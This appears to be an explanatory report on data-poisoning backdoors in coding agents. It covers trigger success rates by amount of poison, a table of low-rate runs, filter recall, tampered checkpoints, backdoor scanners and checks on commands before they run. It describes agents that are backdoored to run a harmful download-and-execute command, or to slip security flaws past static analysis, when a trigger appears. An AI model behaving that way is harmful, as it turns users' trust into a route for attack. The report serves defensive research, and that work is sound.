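On 300 ordinary command-line requests, none of the poisoned agents produced the harmful command at any stage of post-training. When the team removed the rare trigger from the tasks used to test it, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses. Hu and colleagues report no equivalent test for the natural trigger, so it is somewhat unclear how precisely the agent recognises it. Clean models never produced the command, with or without a trigger.

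The poisoning did not affect ability either. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. As finished agents, they chose the right program to run in 67.2% of requests, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and wrote exactly the expected command in 11.5%, compared with 11.9%.

The model had learned the general pattern of the natural trigger, so blocking the exact trigger texts found in the poisoned documents would not have helped against it. Right after fine-tuning, the trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts when its wording was new to the model and on 92.2% when the wording came from the poisoned documents.

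### Fewer poisoned documents

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the stronger design used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' best-known result. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts, but could afford only one training run for each. The table shows the results of those runs for the rare trigger, using the generous measure of success.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Success after all training |
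|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

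The run with 2,500 documents is the most worrying, since it implies that one poisoned token in 200,000 can affect a finished agent. With the trigger, the agent produced the command at least once on only about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and in roughly one response in 1,400 overall. But it never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real.

Single runs do not reliably show how success depends on the amount of poison. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts as the models got larger, so success did not rise steadily with model size. The 20.8% success rate, from a model with 1.7 billion weights, was also higher than in all three runs of that size at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which reached 9.4% at most. The 20.0% in the first row is the highest of three runs that averaged 10.5%, so the drop to 0.8% may be steeper than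 usual.

The natural trigger did not work in any of the low-rate runs, but the team tested the largest model with only 250 documents in those runs. It is unknown whether the trigger works in that model between 250 and 500,000 documents, the range that matters most for judging how practical the attack is.

Across both triggers, all five runs with 250 documents ended at 0%. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, who tested a simpler behaviour before any post-training and used much longer documents, at about 1,680 tokens each compared with about 200 here. In total tokens, their 250 documents are closer to the 2,500 documents in the table than to the 250 in these runs.

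### How much a filter would have to catch

Hu and colleagues think that filters would need near-perfect recall to stop this attack. The amount of poison is small, and the same amount was more effective on larger models. Poisoned documents in ordinary prose also contain little that a filter for known patterns or anomalies could detect, especially when the trigger is ordinary text too.

The low-rate runs only partly support this. A filter with 90% recall would cut 500,000 poisoned documents to 50,000. In the largest model, the rare trigger's success rate was 20.0% with 500,000 documents and 0.8% with 50,000, so an imperfect filter could help considerably. But in the middle-sized model, the success rate was 20.8% with 50,000 documents. A filter would need to catch 99.95% of the poisoned documents to leave only 250, the one number at which the attack failed in every run.

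Filtering also discards clean text. At the lowest poisoning rate tested on the largest model, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard a billion clean tokens to remove at most 500,000 poisoned ones. Missing the poison can be worse, because a developer who discovers it after training and wants a model that never learned from it has to repeat pretraining, which took about 94% of the compute for the largest model.

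The team added the poisoned documents to FineWeb, a public corpus of web text that its builders had already filtered, so the poison never had to pass those filters. In Graf and colleagues' study of planted web comments, an attacker needed about 25 comments for each one that reached the training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments to get 2,500 documents into the training set, and 12.5 million to get 500,000 in.

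It is also unclear how far the results apply to mined code. Technical instructions look normal in many kinds of web text, but a code corpus is mostly program files and passes through different filters. Some developers give more weight to high-quality data in a stage between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues do not know how this stage would affect a backdoor.

Besides screening for poison, the team suggests choosing trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Both methods need records of where each document came from and reduce the variety of the data. The team did not measure the protection or the loss in quality.

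### Poisoned fine-tuning data and tampered checkpoints

Many developers do not pretrain their own models. They download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and fine-tune it on a dataset that may also come from someone else. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how attackers can use poisoned post-training datasets and checkpoints to make coding agents run malicious code. The report is from Microsoft's Defender Research team and its AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them.

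A fine-tuning dataset is small enough to screen far more closely than a pretraining corpus. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on about 144,000 examples, and researchers have tried spectral signatures and KillBadCode on some larger datasets. Reading all 144,000 at two minutes each would still take one person 4,800 hours, or more than two working years.

Screening data does not protect against someone altering a checkpoint directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons could backdoor a capable agent. The technique requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could detect the anomalous changes when they examined the weights. Ordinary training changes weights throughout a network,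 so a backdoor learned from poisoned data may not stand out as the edited neurons do.

The safeguards on platforms that distribute models mostly protect the files. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes a safer file format that keeps a checkpoint from running hidden code when someone loads it, though it cannot prevent harmful behaviour the model has learned. Hugging Face also offers automated scanning and digital signatures, which few publishers have adopted, and platforms share no standard check of a model's integrity. A signature can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but it would be just as valid if the publisher had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

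A developer can also search the finished model for a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that extracts traces of the training data, looks for recurring patterns, reconstructs possible triggers and then classifies the model as suspicious or not. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that Microsoft tested it on 47 backdoored models, including some that insert security flaws into code. The scanner only runs the model, so it needs no retraining and does not lower the model's quality. A trigger is probably easier to reconstruct if it is one fixed string than if it is a broad family of ordinary texts.

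### Checking actions before they run

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually run a harmful command, and a safeguard can check for that command regardless of how the model learned it. Removing the trigger from the agent's input is a poor alternative when the trigger is ordinary text that users need for their work.

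One of the listed safeguards is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a command can do. A developer can also give the agent only the permissions its task requires and block any command that isn't on an approved list. The agent can ask a person to confirm risky operations, or a separate classifier can judge each command before it runs.

The team did not test any of these against their backdoor, so there are no figures for recall or overhead. The fixed command in their experiment should be fairly easy to catch, since downloading a program from an unfamiliar address and immediately running it is recognisable. But agents also install software for legitimate reasons, and a rule against all downloads would stop some of that work. If an agent ran 1,000 commands a day and a classifier wrongly stopped 1% of them, the user would get ten false alarms a day. Action checks discard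 no training data, but they take up computing time and the user's attention for as long as the agent is in use.

They also give little protection when the harm lies in the code an agent writes. An agent can add a subtle security flaw just by editing a file and running the usual tests, which can all look legitimate. The developer would have to find the flaw through code review or static analysis, and the disguised code in the CodeBreaker attack could pass static analysis. Hu and colleagues consider this kind of backdoor particularly concerning. They do not know whether one planted in pretraining would last as well as one that produces a fixed command, because the agent would have to devise a new flaw for each program.
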